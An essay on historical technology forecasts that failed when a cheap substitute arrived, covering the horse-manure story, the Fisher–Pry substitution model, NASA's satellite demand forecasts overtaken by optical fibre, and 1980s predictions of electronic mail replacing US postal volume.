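# Technology forecasts that missed a cheap substitute, and what they teach about forecasting AI

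## Why extending a trend fails when a substitute arrives

Technology forecasts predict which machines and processes will arrive, when they will arrive, how well they will work and how widely they will spread. Governments, armies and companies use these forecasts to decide what to build and fund. A common method is to measure how fast something has been changing and assume that it will keep changing at that rate. This works often enough to be worth using, but it tends to fail when a different technology takes over the job and the old rate no longer applies. Forecasts about satellites, text messages and energy have gone wrong this way, and forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) can too.

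The usual example is the "great horse manure crisis of 1894", which the historian Stephen Davies described in *The Great Horse-Manure Crisis of 1894* (2004), published by the Foundation for Economic Education, an American free-market organisation. In his account, a writer in the Times of London estimated in 1894 that every street in the city would be under nine feet of manure within 50 years. Four years later, the first international urban planning conference, in New York, ended after three of its planned ten days because no delegate could see a solution. The problem disappeared when motor vehicles replaced horses.

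The forecaster who could not imagine the car may never have existed. Nobody has found the Times article, and the Times has since disowned the quotation. The Attic of Gallimaufry's *Crisis of 1894* (2020), a page on a personal website, traced the story back and found no reference to a panic before Davies's essay. 99% Invisible's *The Big Crapple*, a podcast's history of New York's horses, carries a note withdrawing the story. Nobody has produced minutes of the 1898 conference either, though a planning meeting apparently took place. Internal combustion engines were already in use in 1894, and by the turn of the century many people expected them to take over much of the world's transport.

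*From Horse Power to Horsepower* (Morris, 2007) repeats the Times story but also gives figures that don't depend on it. New York and Brooklyn had at least 150,000 horses in 1880, which produced three to four million pounds of manure a day. In ten large American cities, the number of teamsters (drivers of horse teams) rose 328% between 1870 and 1900, while the population rose 105%. Railways had made the problem worse, because goods sent by rail needed a horse and cart at both ends. So anyone extending the trend in 1900 would have had thirty years of steady growth to go on, plus a recent example of a new transport technology increasing the demand for horses.

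Americans bought 4,192 cars in 1900 and 356,000 in 1912, growth of about 45% a year. Morris reports that 1912 was also the year cars first outnumbered horses in New York's traffic counts. Machines replaced horses one function at a time. Electric streetcars had already taken most of the passengers, and trucks finished replacing horse carts only in the 1920s. In Nautilus' *Did Cars Save Our Cities From Horses?*, the historian Martin Melosi objects to the idea of a clean break between eras.

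### What a trend leaves out

*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) describes trend extrapolation as fitting a line or curve to historical data and then extending it forward. This method rests on the assumption that the future is a logical extension of the past, according to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010). The council warns that extrapolation becomes less reliable when the forces behind the trend change substantially.

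One trend of this kind matters especially for costs. The experience curve is the pattern in which the cost of making something falls by a fixed share each time cumulative output, the total number ever made, doubles. If n is cumulative output, the cost of the nth unit is

C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b)

and every doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). With a 20% fall per doubling, ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold increase in cumulative output) take almost 90% off the cost. Lyneis (1993), in *A Dynamic Model of Technology Diffusion*, draws the curve with the logarithm of price against the logarithm of accumulated volume. On those axes it is a straight line, which makes it very easy to extend.

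An experience curve describes a single technology. A product that has sold a billion units must sell another billion for its unit cost to fall by the next 20%, while a newcomer that has sold ten thousand needs only another ten thousand. The newcomer can therefore start out far more expensive and still overtake the older product. The older product's cost data, however long and clean, can't be used to predict whether that will happen.

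The *incumbent* is the technology that does a job at the time of the forecast. A *substitute* is a different technology that comes to do the same job. A *bypass* happens when a substitute makes the incumbent's trend irrelevant to the quantity being forecast. In *Technological Learning, Technological Substitution and Technological Change*, Robinson similarly distinguishes small, more or less continuous improvements to existing products from the discontinuous arrival of radically new ones.

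The incumbent's sales equal D × (1 − f), where D is total demand for the job and f is the substitute's share of it. In a bypass the mistake is in f, which plain extrapolation leaves at zero. Forecasts also fail for other reasons. A forecaster can get D wrong. If London's trade had halved, a forecast of its horse numbers would have failed even without the car. The incumbent may also improve faster or slower than it used to, which makes the forecast growth rate wrong. Or the technology in the forecast may never work. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed human hibernation for months or years among the innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, counts that entry among their four worst.

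Suppose the forecaster had known the true future demand for the job and the true future cost and performance of the existing technology. If the forecast would still have been wrong, a substitute bypassed that technology; otherwise, the error was an ordinary one. The answer can depend on which trend the forecaster extended. When oxygen furnaces displaced open-hearth furnaces in steelmaking, a forecast of open-hearth capacity was bound to fail, but a forecast of total steel output could still have been right.

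### How a substitute grows

The standard model of the process comes from Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*. They fitted one type of curve to 17 replacements, among them synthetic for natural rubber and detergent for soap. In their model the odds of the substitute, meaning its market share divided by the incumbent's, grow exponentially:

f / (1 − f) = e^(c(t − h))

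Here h is the date at which the two technologies split the market evenly, and c sets the speed. Equivalently, df/dt = c × f × (1 − f), so the share f changes slowly near zero, fastest at one half, and slowly again near one. The logarithm of the odds, f/(1 − f), forms a straight line when plotted against time. Peterka (1977), in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, a study for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, reports that historical data follow that line with a precision unusual for economic models.

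Fisher and Pry measured speed by the takeover time, the years a substitute needs to go from 10% of the market to 90%. The odds rise from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, so the takeover time is ln 81 / c, or about 4.4/c. In Peterka's table, the takeover time was 58 years for synthetic rubber, 42 years for open-hearth steel against the older Bessemer process, and only 10.5 years for oxygen steel against open-hearth.

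If a substitute has a takeover time of 10 years, c is 0.44 and the odds rise by about 55% a year. Growing from 1% of the market to 10% raises the odds from 1/99 to 1/9, a factor of 11, which takes ln 11 / 0.44, or about 5.5 years. Growing from 0.1% to 1% takes about 5.3 years before that. So a technology that will go from 10% to 90% of the market in a decade has already spent more than ten years with a share that is easy to dismiss.

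When the substitute has a 1% share, it is gaining about half a percentage point a year. A long-range planner who extends that gain in a straight line would forecast a 6% share after ten years, whereas the model gives 45%.

The incumbent's own figures are even less useful. If the whole market grows by 5% a year, the incumbent's growth rate is roughly 5% minus c × f. Its sales therefore keep rising until the substitute holds about 11% of the market, nearly six years after it held 1%. The table shows this example, with total sales in year 0 set at 100. The last column is a forecast made by extending the growth in the incumbent's sales from years 0 to 5.

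| Year | Substitute's share | Incumbent's sales | Incumbent's sales, extending years 0–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99 | 99 |
| 5 | 8% | 117 | 117 |
| 10 | 45% | 90 | 138 |
| 15 | 88% | 25 | 163 |

By year 15, the forecast is more than six times the actual figure, even though it was based on accurate data showing five years of healthy growth.

The model is easier to use in hindsight. It assumes that c stays constant once substitution has begun, but outside events can change it. The worst fits in Fisher and Pry's set come from synthetic rubber, which governments pushed hard during the Second World War. Most of their cases are also substitutions that succeeded. A product that never gets past 2% of its market has the same early history as one on its way to 90%, so a forecaster cannot use the formula to tell them apart. Fisher and Pry also put the halfway point for plastic replacing metal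 in cars at 1981, but cars are still mostly metal.

Peterka concedes a more basic limit, which is that the model "cannot forecast the birth of a new technology". Someone has to add the new technology by hand, using a separate estimate of its economics, as Peterka did for nuclear energy. Fisher–Pry improves on extending the incumbent's trend once a substitute has a few per cent of the market, but forecasters need other ways to allow for technologies that nobody has yet built.

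### When the next unit is almost free

The Fisher–Pry model describes shares of a market but not the market's size. Peterka treats total production as a separate question, which is reasonable for detergent and soap because a household has about the same amount of washing whichever it uses. It is much less reasonable when the substitute is so cheap to use that people start doing far more of the activity it is used for.

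Whether that happens depends largely on how the costs divide between fixed and marginal. A system's *fixed cost*, F, is the cost of building it, however many units it then produces. Its *marginal cost*, m, is the cost of producing one more unit. If the system produces N units, the average cost per unit is F/N + m. When m is large, average cost soon stops falling, because every unit uses up labour, fuel or material, but when m is close to zero, average cost keeps falling for as long as N grows.

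In a hypothetical example, an incumbent service costs 10 cents a unit and has negligible fixed cost. The substitute costs $100 million to build and a hundredth of a cent per unit after that, so it becomes cheaper than the incumbent at about one billion units. If the present market is two billion units, an analyst who compares the two at that volume finds that the substitute costs about 5 cents a unit, which is a good saving but not a dramatic one. At 100 billion units, the substitute costs about a ninth of a cent per unit, or about one-ninetieth of the incumbent's cost. The analyst calculated correctly but used a volume that reflected the old cost of 10 cents a unit.

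Demand estimates have the same weakness. If the incumbent's price has always been between 8 and 12 cents, the data only show how customers respond to prices in that range. They don't show demand at a ninth of a cent, when people will find uses that nobody would have paid for before. If the price falls 90-fold, use has to grow 90-fold to keep revenue level, so a forecast can greatly underestimate use and still overestimate revenue.

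Price need not fall as far as cost, because someone has to pay the fixed cost and a seller without competitors can keep the price up. Even if the price does fall, people may not want more of the product. Near-zero marginal cost therefore makes a very large forecasting error possible, but not certain. The car was a milder case because every extra mile still cost fuel and wear, yet Morris describes an enormous growth in travel after it replaced the horse.

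### How often forecasts come true

Trend forecasts can go wrong in many ways, but they still have a better record than the obvious alternatives.

The best-known check is Albright (2002), *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, which assessed Kahn and Wiener's full list of 100 innovations for the year 2000. Eight judges with industrial and academic backgrounds rated every forecast on a five-point scale. By Muehlhauser's account about 45% passed, though Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, compared with fewer than about half in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost that already existed in computing and communication in 1967 and then continued. This explanation was made after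 the fact and rests on a single list, but it fits the forecasters' better results where they had a good trend to extend.

One of the four best-rated forecasts was for cheap, high-capacity communication worldwide, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". It described a capability without specifying the technology, so its accuracy didn't depend on whether satellites or light pipes prevailed.

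Quantitative methods also did better than expert opinion in larger samples, though the results were weaker overall. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only the method and the time horizon significantly affected accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when an event would happen, and experts were best at predicting whether it would. The project had verified 310 forecasts, and a 2012 extension raised the number to 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). A forecast counted as a success if the event came within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years. Even so, only 38 to 39% of forecasts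 up to ten years ahead succeeded, and 14% of longer ones.

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 forecasts of ten years or more, on subjects from population to energy. Quantitative trend analysis succeeded in 38 of 80 cases (48%) and expert opinion in 10 of 61 (16%). The gap probably reflects differences between a few documents as much as between the methods. All but one of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 study, and the quantitative forecasts included a NASA report on space, with 19 of 28 right, and a United Nations report on agriculture, with 2 of 10 right.

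The most favorable result is for military technology. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) evaluated 81 statements about the year 2020 from five sources from the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements for accuracy from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts averaged 0.87 for information technologies such as sensing, cyber warfare and command systems, and 0.65 for physical ones such as weapons and vehicles. Albright found much the same split.

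Much of the gap between Kott and Perconti's 0.76 and Fye and colleagues' 14% comes from how the studies measured success. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if anyone in a technologically developed country had a tested prototype, offered it for sale or used it experimentally, and they did not mark a forecast down if the technology arrived early. This test shows whether a technology can exist, but not how many people use it, what it costs, or whether something else does the job better, which are the things a substitute changes. So information technology could be the field where forecasts of capability do best and also one where forecasts of price and use go badly wrong.

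Predicting no change is not a safe alternative either. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions of no change did no better than predictions of change.

All of these studies start from forecasts that somebody made, so they leave out substitutes that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti describe the omission of such false negatives as perhaps "far more profound" than their study's other limitations, and they consider missing a technology as serious as wrongly predicting one. Suppose a planner in 1900 was right about asphalt, streetcars and the growth of New York, but didn't foresee the car and ordered twenty years' worth of stables. He could still have scored well on any of these tests, because they would have counted only the forecasts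 he made.

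## Communications satellites and optical fibre

A forecaster can know about a substitute and still misjudge its effect. Between 1979 and 1983, NASA paid for a series of forecasts of US demand for communications satellites. The contractors included optical fibre in their work, and one of them estimated that by 2000 satellites would be cheaper than fibre on all but the shorter routes, but fibre took over the telephone traffic.

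A communications satellite is a radio relay. The ones NASA had in mind sit in geostationary orbit, 22,300 miles above the equator, where they match the Earth's rotation and stay over one spot. Each carries transponders, which receive signals and send them back down. A typical transponder in 1980 could handle about 1,000 one-way voice channels. An optical fibre is a hair-thin strand of glass that carries information as pulses of light.

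In 1980 the American long-distance market relied mainly on microwave radio towers and copper coaxial cables. Satellites and fibre were possible substitutes, but neither had much of the market. Across the oceans, satellites were already established alongside copper cables.

### Running out of room in orbit

American satellites worked in two frequency bands, C-band (6 and 4 GHz) and Ku-band (roughly 14 and 11 GHz). Satellites that share a band interfere with each other if they sit too close together, so the orbit has room for only a limited number in each band. NASA wanted to open a third band, Ka-band (30 and 20 GHz), which offered much more capacity but lost more of its signal in heavy rain. The case for developing it depended on whether the older bands would fill up.

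*Telecommunication Service Markets Through the Year 2000* (Stevenson, 1979) described NASA's plan for Ford Aerospace and Hughes Aircraft to design satellite systems, and for Western Union and the International Telephone and Telegraph Corporation (ITT) to forecast the traffic. Western Union had launched its first satellite in 1974 and ITT was also a carrier, so both had an interest in what the forecasts showed.

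The forecasters started with past use of each service, such as private lines and business calls, and projected it forward using trends and regression analysis. They then adjusted this baseline for events that might change it, including new regulation, a rapid rise in energy costs and the widespread adoption of fibre. They gave each event a probability, a likely date and an estimated effect on traffic. The adjustments raised expected voice traffic in 2000 by 7%. At this stage, the forecasters treated fibre as one of several things that might change the amount of traffic, and left its share of that traffic for later.

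ARINC Research's *30/20 GHz Communications Satellite Trunking Network Study* (1981), a contractor's report for NASA, relied on Western Union's forecast that voice traffic would grow by 9.9% a year during the 1980s, data by 17.6% and video by 4.9%. At those rates, voice traffic would grow to 2.6 times its original level in ten years, data to 5 times and video to 1.6 times. Voice made up about 88% of the traffic in 1980 and data about 1%, so the voice forecast largely determined the total.

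ITT forecast that total traffic would grow 5.3-fold between 1980 and 2000. In *Market Capture by 30/20 GHz Satellite Systems*, ITT's report to NASA, Gamble and Saporta assumed that ground networks, including fibre, would grow 2.5-fold, enough to carry 47% of the traffic in 2000. They estimated that C-band satellites could carry another 5% and Ku-band satellites 17%, leaving 31% that only Ka-band satellites could carry.

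The overflow depended on the assumption that ground networks would grow 2.5-fold. If they had grown a little over fourfold, there would have been no overflow. Gamble and Saporta warned that capacity could differ greatly from their estimates.

Kratochvil, Bowyer and colleagues (1983), in *Satellite Provided Fixed Communications Services*, updated Western Union's forecast using more steps. They forecast 31 services separately, then removed local traffic, calls over distances too short for satellites to be cheaper, and traffic that carriers would keep on equipment they already owned. They converted the rest into the number of transponders required. In their middle estimate, the country needed 263 transponders in 1980 and would need 1,044 in 1990 and 2,469 in 2000. C-band and Ku-band together had room for about 960 in 1990 and 1,140 in 2000, so the two bands would fill up around 1990, or around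 1993 if demand turned out low and capacity high.

The forecast had long-distance voice traffic growing about 7-fold between 1980 and 2000, but the voice traffic available to satellites growing 34-fold, from 11% of the total to 51%. If that share had stayed at 11%, the figure for 2000 would have been less than a quarter as large. Voice accounted for 73% of the transponders needed in 2000, so the predicted shortage depended on satellites winning telephone traffic from cables and radio, mainly by being cheaper.

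The largest demand forecasts were for videoconferencing. Future Systems Incorporated's *Cross-Impact Study of Foreign Satellite Communications on NASA's 30/20 GHz Program* (1980) forecast that in 2000 the world would need about 5,000 transponders for voice and data, plus 33,000 for videoconferencing, which had used 7 in 1980. The consultants ran their analysis with and without the videoconferencing figure because they considered it so uncertain. People did eventually hold a huge number of video meetings, but over the internet.

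### ARINC's comparison of satellites and fibre

ARINC Research compared the costs of satellites and fibre directly. It started with Western Union's traffic forecast, subtracted what existing systems could carry, and divided the rest among pairs of cities in networks of 10, 20 and 40 cities. The smallest network linked New York, Los Angeles, Chicago, Philadelphia, Detroit, San Francisco, Houston, Washington, Boston and Dallas.

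The Ka-band satellite of 1990 would have 12 beams, each aimed at one city and carrying 500 million bits a second. An onboard switch would route traffic between beams, and total throughput would be 12 billion bits a second. By 2000 the satellite would have 20 beams of a billion bits a second each and a throughput of 20 billion. ARINC Research put the cost in orbit at $125 million for the 1990 model and $137 million for the 2000 model, in 1980 dollars, with a ten-year life. The satellite's yearly cost per unit of throughput would therefore fall by about 35% during the 1990s.

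The study used ITT's estimates for three ground-based competitors, microwave radio, coaxial cable and fibre. Fibre was the most expensive of the three on short circuits in 1980 but would be the cheapest by 1990, so ARINC dropped the other two. It then calculated the yearly cost of carrying everything by satellite, everything by fibre, or using fibre up to 200, 500 or 800 miles and satellites beyond. The table gives yearly costs in millions of 1980 dollars. The last column gives the crossover point, the distance beyond which satellites were cheaper.

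| Network | Year | All by satellite | All by fibre | Crossover point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cities | 1990 | 105 | 156 | 500 miles |
| 10 cities | 2000 | 183 | 562 | 200 miles |
| 20 cities | 1990 | 178 | 275 | 500 miles |
| 20 cities | 2000 | 303 | 994 | 200 miles |
| 40 cities | 1990 | 515 | 496 | 800 miles |
| 40 cities | 2000 | 468 | 1,792 | 200 miles |

In the 10-city network, 75% of traffic travelled more than 500 miles and 96% travelled more than 200 miles. Moving the crossover point from 500 to 200 miles would therefore leave fibre with about 4% of the traffic. ARINC concluded that competition from Ka-band satellites would "essentially eliminate" fibre from that network by 2000.

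A satellite circuit costs the same whether the two cities are 300 miles apart or 3,000. ARINC's formula for fibre made the yearly cost of a circuit proportional to its length in miles, m, raised to the power 0.7. If a satellite circuit costs S and a fibre circuit costs A × m^0.7, the two are equal at

m* = (S/A)^(1/0.7)

This makes the crossover point very sensitive to A, the cost of fibre. Halving A multiplies the crossover distance by about 2.7.

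ARINC assumed that A would stop falling. In ITT's estimates, the annual cost of a 500-mile fibre circuit, per video channel per mile, fell 44% from $993 in 1980 to $552 in 1990, then 2% to $541 in 2000. Meanwhile, satellites kept improving throughout the 1990s.

Using ARINC's own formula, I roughly calculate that the crossover point in 2000 would have been about 450 miles instead of 200 if fibre costs had fallen by another 44% in the 1990s. With fibre at a sixth of the assumed cost, it would have been about 2,600 miles, nearly the width of the country. These distances are approximate, because ARINC tried only a few crossover points and real satellite costs depend on how full the satellites are. Still, extrapolating the trend in fibre's cost would have given a better forecast than ARINC's.

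ARINC's other important assumption was that the cost of fibre rose in proportion to capacity, so that twice the traffic cost twice as much. It scaled its fibre costs from those of systems carrying 90 million bits a second. Between 1990 and 2000 the cost of an all-fibre network rises 3.6-fold in every row of the table, in step with the traffic, while the cost of an all-satellite network for 10 or 20 cities rises only 1.7-fold. The model therefore gave economies of scale to satellites but not to fibre. ARINC remarked that its results would be almost the same with microwave radio in place of fibre. That was true of the fibre in its model, which cost about a tenth less than radio and whose cost rose with traffic in much the same way.

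A fibre cable had an estimated life of 33 years, so a carrier that laid one in 1990 would still own it long after satellites were forecast to become cheaper. ARINC therefore suggested limiting fibre to 200 miles from the start in a 20-city network. This would cost slightly more in 1990 ($255 per video channel per mile instead of $243) but less in 2000 ($112 instead of $137). The advice treated the long life of long-distance cable as a reason not to buy it, although it was one of the cable's main advantages.

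### Why more capacity on a fibre costs so little

Most of the cost of a new fibre route is fixed. The owner has to get permission to cross the land, dig a trench, buy the cable and bury it. The glass can carry far more information than its first users need. In 1980s systems, the electronics limited capacity, because the laser at one end could only switch on and off so fast and the detector at the other end could only read the pulses so fast. A carrier that wanted more capacity could replace those devices and leave the cable in the ground.

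This was already happening a few years after ARINC's report. Layton's mid-1980s article *Will Satellites and Optical Fiber Collide or Coexist?* described a single pair of fibres carrying 560 million bits a second, "limited only by user need and matched electronics at each termination point". That is six times the rate ARINC assumed in its cost estimates for both 1990 and 2000. At ARINC's figure of 64,000 bits a second per call, a pair of fibres could carry about 8,700 simultaneous calls instead of about 1,400.

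Long routes were harder to upgrade at first. Light fades as it travels, so early systems needed repeaters that turned the signal into electricity and back into light, and each repeater worked at one speed. Engineers could replace repeaters on land, but doing so on the seabed was impractical. In the 1990s, optical amplifiers solved much of this problem by strengthening the light directly, whatever the speed of the signal. They could also strengthen many colours of light at once, and each colour could carry its own stream of data. After that, new equipment at its ends could multiply the capacity of a cable thousands of miles long.

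Once a satellite or fibre link is running, one more call costs its owner almost nothing until the link is full. Expanding capacity costs much more with satellites than with fibre. A satellite operator has to build and launch another spacecraft, find a place for it in orbit, and replace it about ten years later, while a fibre owner with a suitable cable only has to buy new electronics.

The distance beyond which satellites became cheaper than fibre depended on the volume of traffic. By Layton's figures, a customer adding a small block of circuits (a standard unit carrying 24 calls) would save money with a satellite on routes longer than about 120 miles. For a block of 2,700 circuits, fibre was cheaper up to 2,500 miles. ARINC had reported one crossover distance for each network and year, but this distance could differ greatly between busy and quiet routes in the same network.

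ARINC also costed a separate direct line between every two cities, which left out the savings from shared routes. When most of the cost is fixed, the cost of one trench can be spread across calls from New York to Chicago, Los Angeles and San Francisco. ARINC considered its assumption generous to fibre because real cables follow shared routes and so cover more miles.

Competition then led companies to lay a lot of fibre. A 1982 settlement ended the government's antitrust case against AT&T, the dominant telephone company, and opened the long-distance market to more rivals, each of which wanted its own network. Gamble and Saporta had expected rights of way and installation to hold back cables, except where carriers could use existing ducts. But in 1983, MCI announced a fibre route from New York to Washington along Amtrak's railway, and a company called Lightnet announced plans to lay fibre along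 5,000 miles of track.

Layton added up the announced projects and estimated that American ground networks could have 8.19 billion circuit miles of capacity by 1990, up from about 1.2 billion in 1984. Satellites would have about 300 million. Not every announced project gets built, but the satellite share was under 4%, so even large cancellations of ground projects would have left satellites far behind. The price of a transponder had already fallen from $13 million in 1981 to about $4 million, and roughly a third of American satellite capacity was idle.

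### What happened to satellite telephone calls

The best record of the change comes from INTELSAT, a cooperative of more than 100 countries that ran most of the world's intercontinental satellite links. In 1976 Roger Rusch, whose team had just won the contract for a new generation of INTELSAT satellites, showed Henry Ford II a chart projecting steady growth in demand for the cooperative's voice circuits. As Rusch recalled decades later in SpaceNews, Ford asked when the demand would begin to saturate.

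INTELSAT's traffic growth slowed sooner than its members expected. *The Future of INTELSAT in a Competitive Environment* (Johnson, 1988), a study for the RAND Corporation, found that annual growth in full-time voice and data circuits had fallen from about 25% in 1980 to 7% in 1987. The members met every year to forecast traffic and showed "a striking tendency to overestimate traffic growth". The INTELSAT director general's forecast of satellite use in 1993 was only 74% of theirs. Comsat, which represented the United States in INTELSAT, applied for permission to invest in new satellites without mentioning any adjustment for competing cables.

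Telephone call minutes between the United States and ten European countries rose nearly eightfold between 1975 and 1986. This was a bypass, so even a forecaster who knew the future demand for calls would have been wrong about satellites.

Fibre can't explain the slowdown up to 1987, though, because the first transatlantic fibre cable, TAT-8, had not yet opened. Johnson listed other causes. The same number of added circuits was a smaller percentage of a larger base, and the boost from direct dialling had worn off. Carriers were also getting more calls out of each circuit, partly by charging less at night. Copper cables were improving, and TAT-7, which opened in 1983, added 4,200 circuits to North Atlantic routes. Growth rebounded to an annual rate of 22% in the first half of 1988, partly because TAT-8 was late.

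Fibre was about to have a much larger effect. TAT-8's theoretical capacity roughly equalled all the voice traffic expected between the United States and western Europe in 1990. TAT-9, with twice the capacity, was due in 1991 or 1992, and a private cable at least as large was under construction. For comparison, all the North Atlantic copper cables in service in 1986 had a total of 11,435 circuits.

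Carriers had a strong reason to fill the new cables. A carrier that had bought capacity on TAT-8 paid almost nothing to activate another channel, but had to keep paying INTELSAT $370 to $390 a month for its half of each satellite circuit. Johnson predicted an abrupt shift to cable as soon as TAT-8 was working well. The shift could happen even if satellites were cheaper per circuit over their lifetime, as some studies still claimed. Callers also preferred cable because it had less delay. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a geostationary satellite and back, so each speaker waits about half a second longer for a reply.

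Past market shares gave little warning, because regulators had helped set them. For years the Federal Communications Commission had required AT&T to send part of its overseas traffic by satellite, which split North Atlantic traffic roughly evenly between satellite and cable. When the commission proposed to drop the rule, AT&T and Comsat negotiated a replacement that would give satellites 55% of AT&T's new circuits in the first year but only 30% by 1995.

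Johnson's main projection carried that 30% forward to 2000 and showed total use of INTELSAT circuits growing by about 7% a year. Johnson called the numbers illustrative and was more pessimistic than INTELSAT, with one set of estimates putting 1995 revenue about 17% below INTELSAT's own forecast. Even so, Johnson expected satellite telephone traffic to grow, although the study was written specifically to consider competition from fibre. According to Rusch in SpaceNews, the number of INTELSAT voice circuits instead dropped "essentially toward zero" as fibre replaced them under the sea and on land.

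The price of a call did not fall as fast as the cost of transmitting it. By Johnson's estimate, a satellite circuit cost about 12 cents per minute of use, while American carriers collected an average of $1.16 a minute for international calls in 1987. Transmission was only about a tenth of the price, so carriers could switch to a cheaper technology without changing the customer's bill much.

### Warnings of oversupply, and the work satellites kept

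Some of NASA's own forecasts did point to a glut. Future Systems Incorporated's *Advanced Technology Satellites in the Commercial Environment* (1984) used the Western Union and ITT figures to estimate how much of the traffic that satellites could carry would actually go to them. For voice in 1980, the consultants estimated 20%. Satellites could have carried only about 11% of all voice traffic, so their share of the total was 2.2%. The consultants expected that share to rise to 11.4% in 2000, far below the half of the market that Western Union thought satellites could economically serve.

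They also gave a good reason for caution. Satellites have a clear advantage when a customer wants one link between two distant points, but a national telephone network picks up and drops off calls at many places along each route. A ground network can do this at almost any repeater site, while a satellite network needs an earth station at each place.

Future Systems Incorporated ran its model with a high and a low traffic forecast. The high forecast led to a need for Ka-band satellites, while the low one, which used ITT's figures for voice, led to a continuing oversupply of transponders. The same NASA programme therefore had both results by March 1984. However, the oversupply resulted from assuming less traffic, and actual telecommunications traffic did not turn out to be much lower.

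Satellites also kept the jobs for which cable is a poor substitute, most clearly television. One satellite signal can reach any number of dishes, so adding another station or home needs no extra transmission capacity, while a cable network must be extended to each new place. Johnson expected INTELSAT's main competition in video to come from other satellites rather than fibre. Satellites also served remote areas with too little traffic to pay for a cable, and by the end of 1987 INTELSAT was leasing capacity to 19 countries for domestic use. Rusch reports that broadcasting and data replaced the lost telephone business. In the years before the article, he adds, satellite operators' revenue was still growing by 3 to 5% a year, and direct-to-home television was growing faster.

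NASA did build its Ka-band satellite. *NASA's Advanced Communications Technology Satellite (ACTS)* (Cosgrove, 1988) describes the plan when launch was due in 1992. ACTS would have narrow beams that could hop electronically between places, an onboard processor to route traffic between the beams, and automatic compensation for rain. Each beam would be 0.27 degrees wide, compared with about seven degrees for a satellite covering the whole country. Concentrating the signal would make it nearly 100 times stronger on the ground and let separate beams reuse the same frequencies. NASA had also planned a laser link between satellites but dropped it for lack of money.

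ACTS reached orbit in 1993, after fibre had already taken the market that the original forecasts described. Commercial operators later used two of its technologies, Ka-band and narrow beams, to sell internet access to homes without good cable connections. SpaceX's Starlink uses Ka-band for some of its links, steers its beams electronically and passes data between satellites by laser. Starlink didn't necessarily grow out of ACTS, and unlike ACTS it uses thousands of satellites in low orbits, where the delay is much shorter. Ka-band did find a large market in internet access, but Western Union had forecast that telephone calls would make up nearly three-quarters of demand in 2000.

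## Letters, text messages and internet messaging

NASA's forecasters knew about optical fibre but underestimated it. Forecasters of American mail, by contrast, recognised decades early that electronic messages could replace much of it, but expected this to happen far too soon.

In 1978 the General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for Congress, estimated in *United States Postal Service* that electronic systems might eventually take 20 to 50% of First-Class Mail, the class that carries letters, bills and payments. Other studies in the late 1970s projected that total mail might start shrinking by the early 1980s, but it grew from about 92 billion pieces in 1977 to 106 billion in 1980.

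### The 1982 forecast

Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) thought those studies were too simple and built a more detailed model. *Implications of Electronic Mail and Message Systems for the U.S. Postal Service* (1982) sorted the mail by content and by whether households or organisations sent and received it. About two-thirds of it could in principle be sent electronically. For each kind of mail, OTA then set a date when a substitute would replace 5% of it and how fast the substitute would spread after that.

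Mail had three possible substitutes. Electronic payments would remove cheques and many bills from the mail. Fully electronic messages would go from one screen to another. In a hybrid service, the sender would submit a letter by computer, and the US Postal Service (USPS) would print it near its destination and deliver it by hand.

OTA used the same S-shaped curve as Fisher and Pry. For many kinds of mail, it assumed 20 years to go from 5% to 75%, or a takeover time of about 22 years. That is about twice as long as oxygen furnaces took to replace open-hearth steel, so OTA was assuming an early start rather than an unusually fast switch. It expected electronic payments to replace 5% of bills and bank statements by 1985, and home computers to carry 5% of letters between households by 1987.

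In its main case, OTA assumed that demand for mail would grow by 2% a year before losses to electronics. It projected that the Postal Service would deliver 118 billion pieces in 1990 and 89 billion in 2000. With 3% growth, the figures were 134 billion and 111 billion. OTA warned against reading the model as a prediction, but advised Congress that mail volume would probably peak within ten years, fall below the 1981 level of 110 billion during the 1990s, and be between 70 and 110 billion in 2000.

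Total mail was actually about 208 billion pieces in 2000, nearly twice the top of that range. It peaked at 213 billion in 2006 and didn't fall below the 1981 level until fiscal 2025, when USPS (2025) counted 108.7 billion, so OTA was about thirty years early. OTA's main case also had First-Class Mail falling to 45 billion pieces by 2000, a level that USPS figures imply it reached in about 2024.

Only part of the error came from overestimating electronic substitution. With 2% growth and no electronic substitutes, OTA's model would have given about 160 billion pieces in 2000, still 48 billion too low. The other 72 billion or so of the gap is mail that OTA expected electronic messages and payments to replace. OTA therefore set D too low and f too high. The split is approximate because some mail had gone electronic by 2000, so total demand was higher than the mail count.

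A forecast that predicts a change too early can do harm if people act on it. GAO's *Implications of Electronic Mail for the Postal Service's Work Force* warned in 1981 that the number of postal workers could fall significantly by 2000, and OTA projected a fall of 20 to 25% from the 667,000 employed in 1980. The Postal Service had about 900,000 workers in 2000. If it had stopped hiring and closed sorting centres to match OTA's projection, it couldn't have handled the mail that arrived.

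### Why computers increased the mail first

First-Class Mail grew by 1.5% a year from 1972 to 1979, 4.0% a year in the 1980s and 1.7% a year in the 1990s, according to Postal Service figures in Post & Parcel's *The USPS is facing several challenges and competitive threats*. Advertising mail grew by 3.7%, 8.6% and 3.2% a year over the same periods. Both grew fastest in the 1980s, when offices and many homes were buying their first computers.

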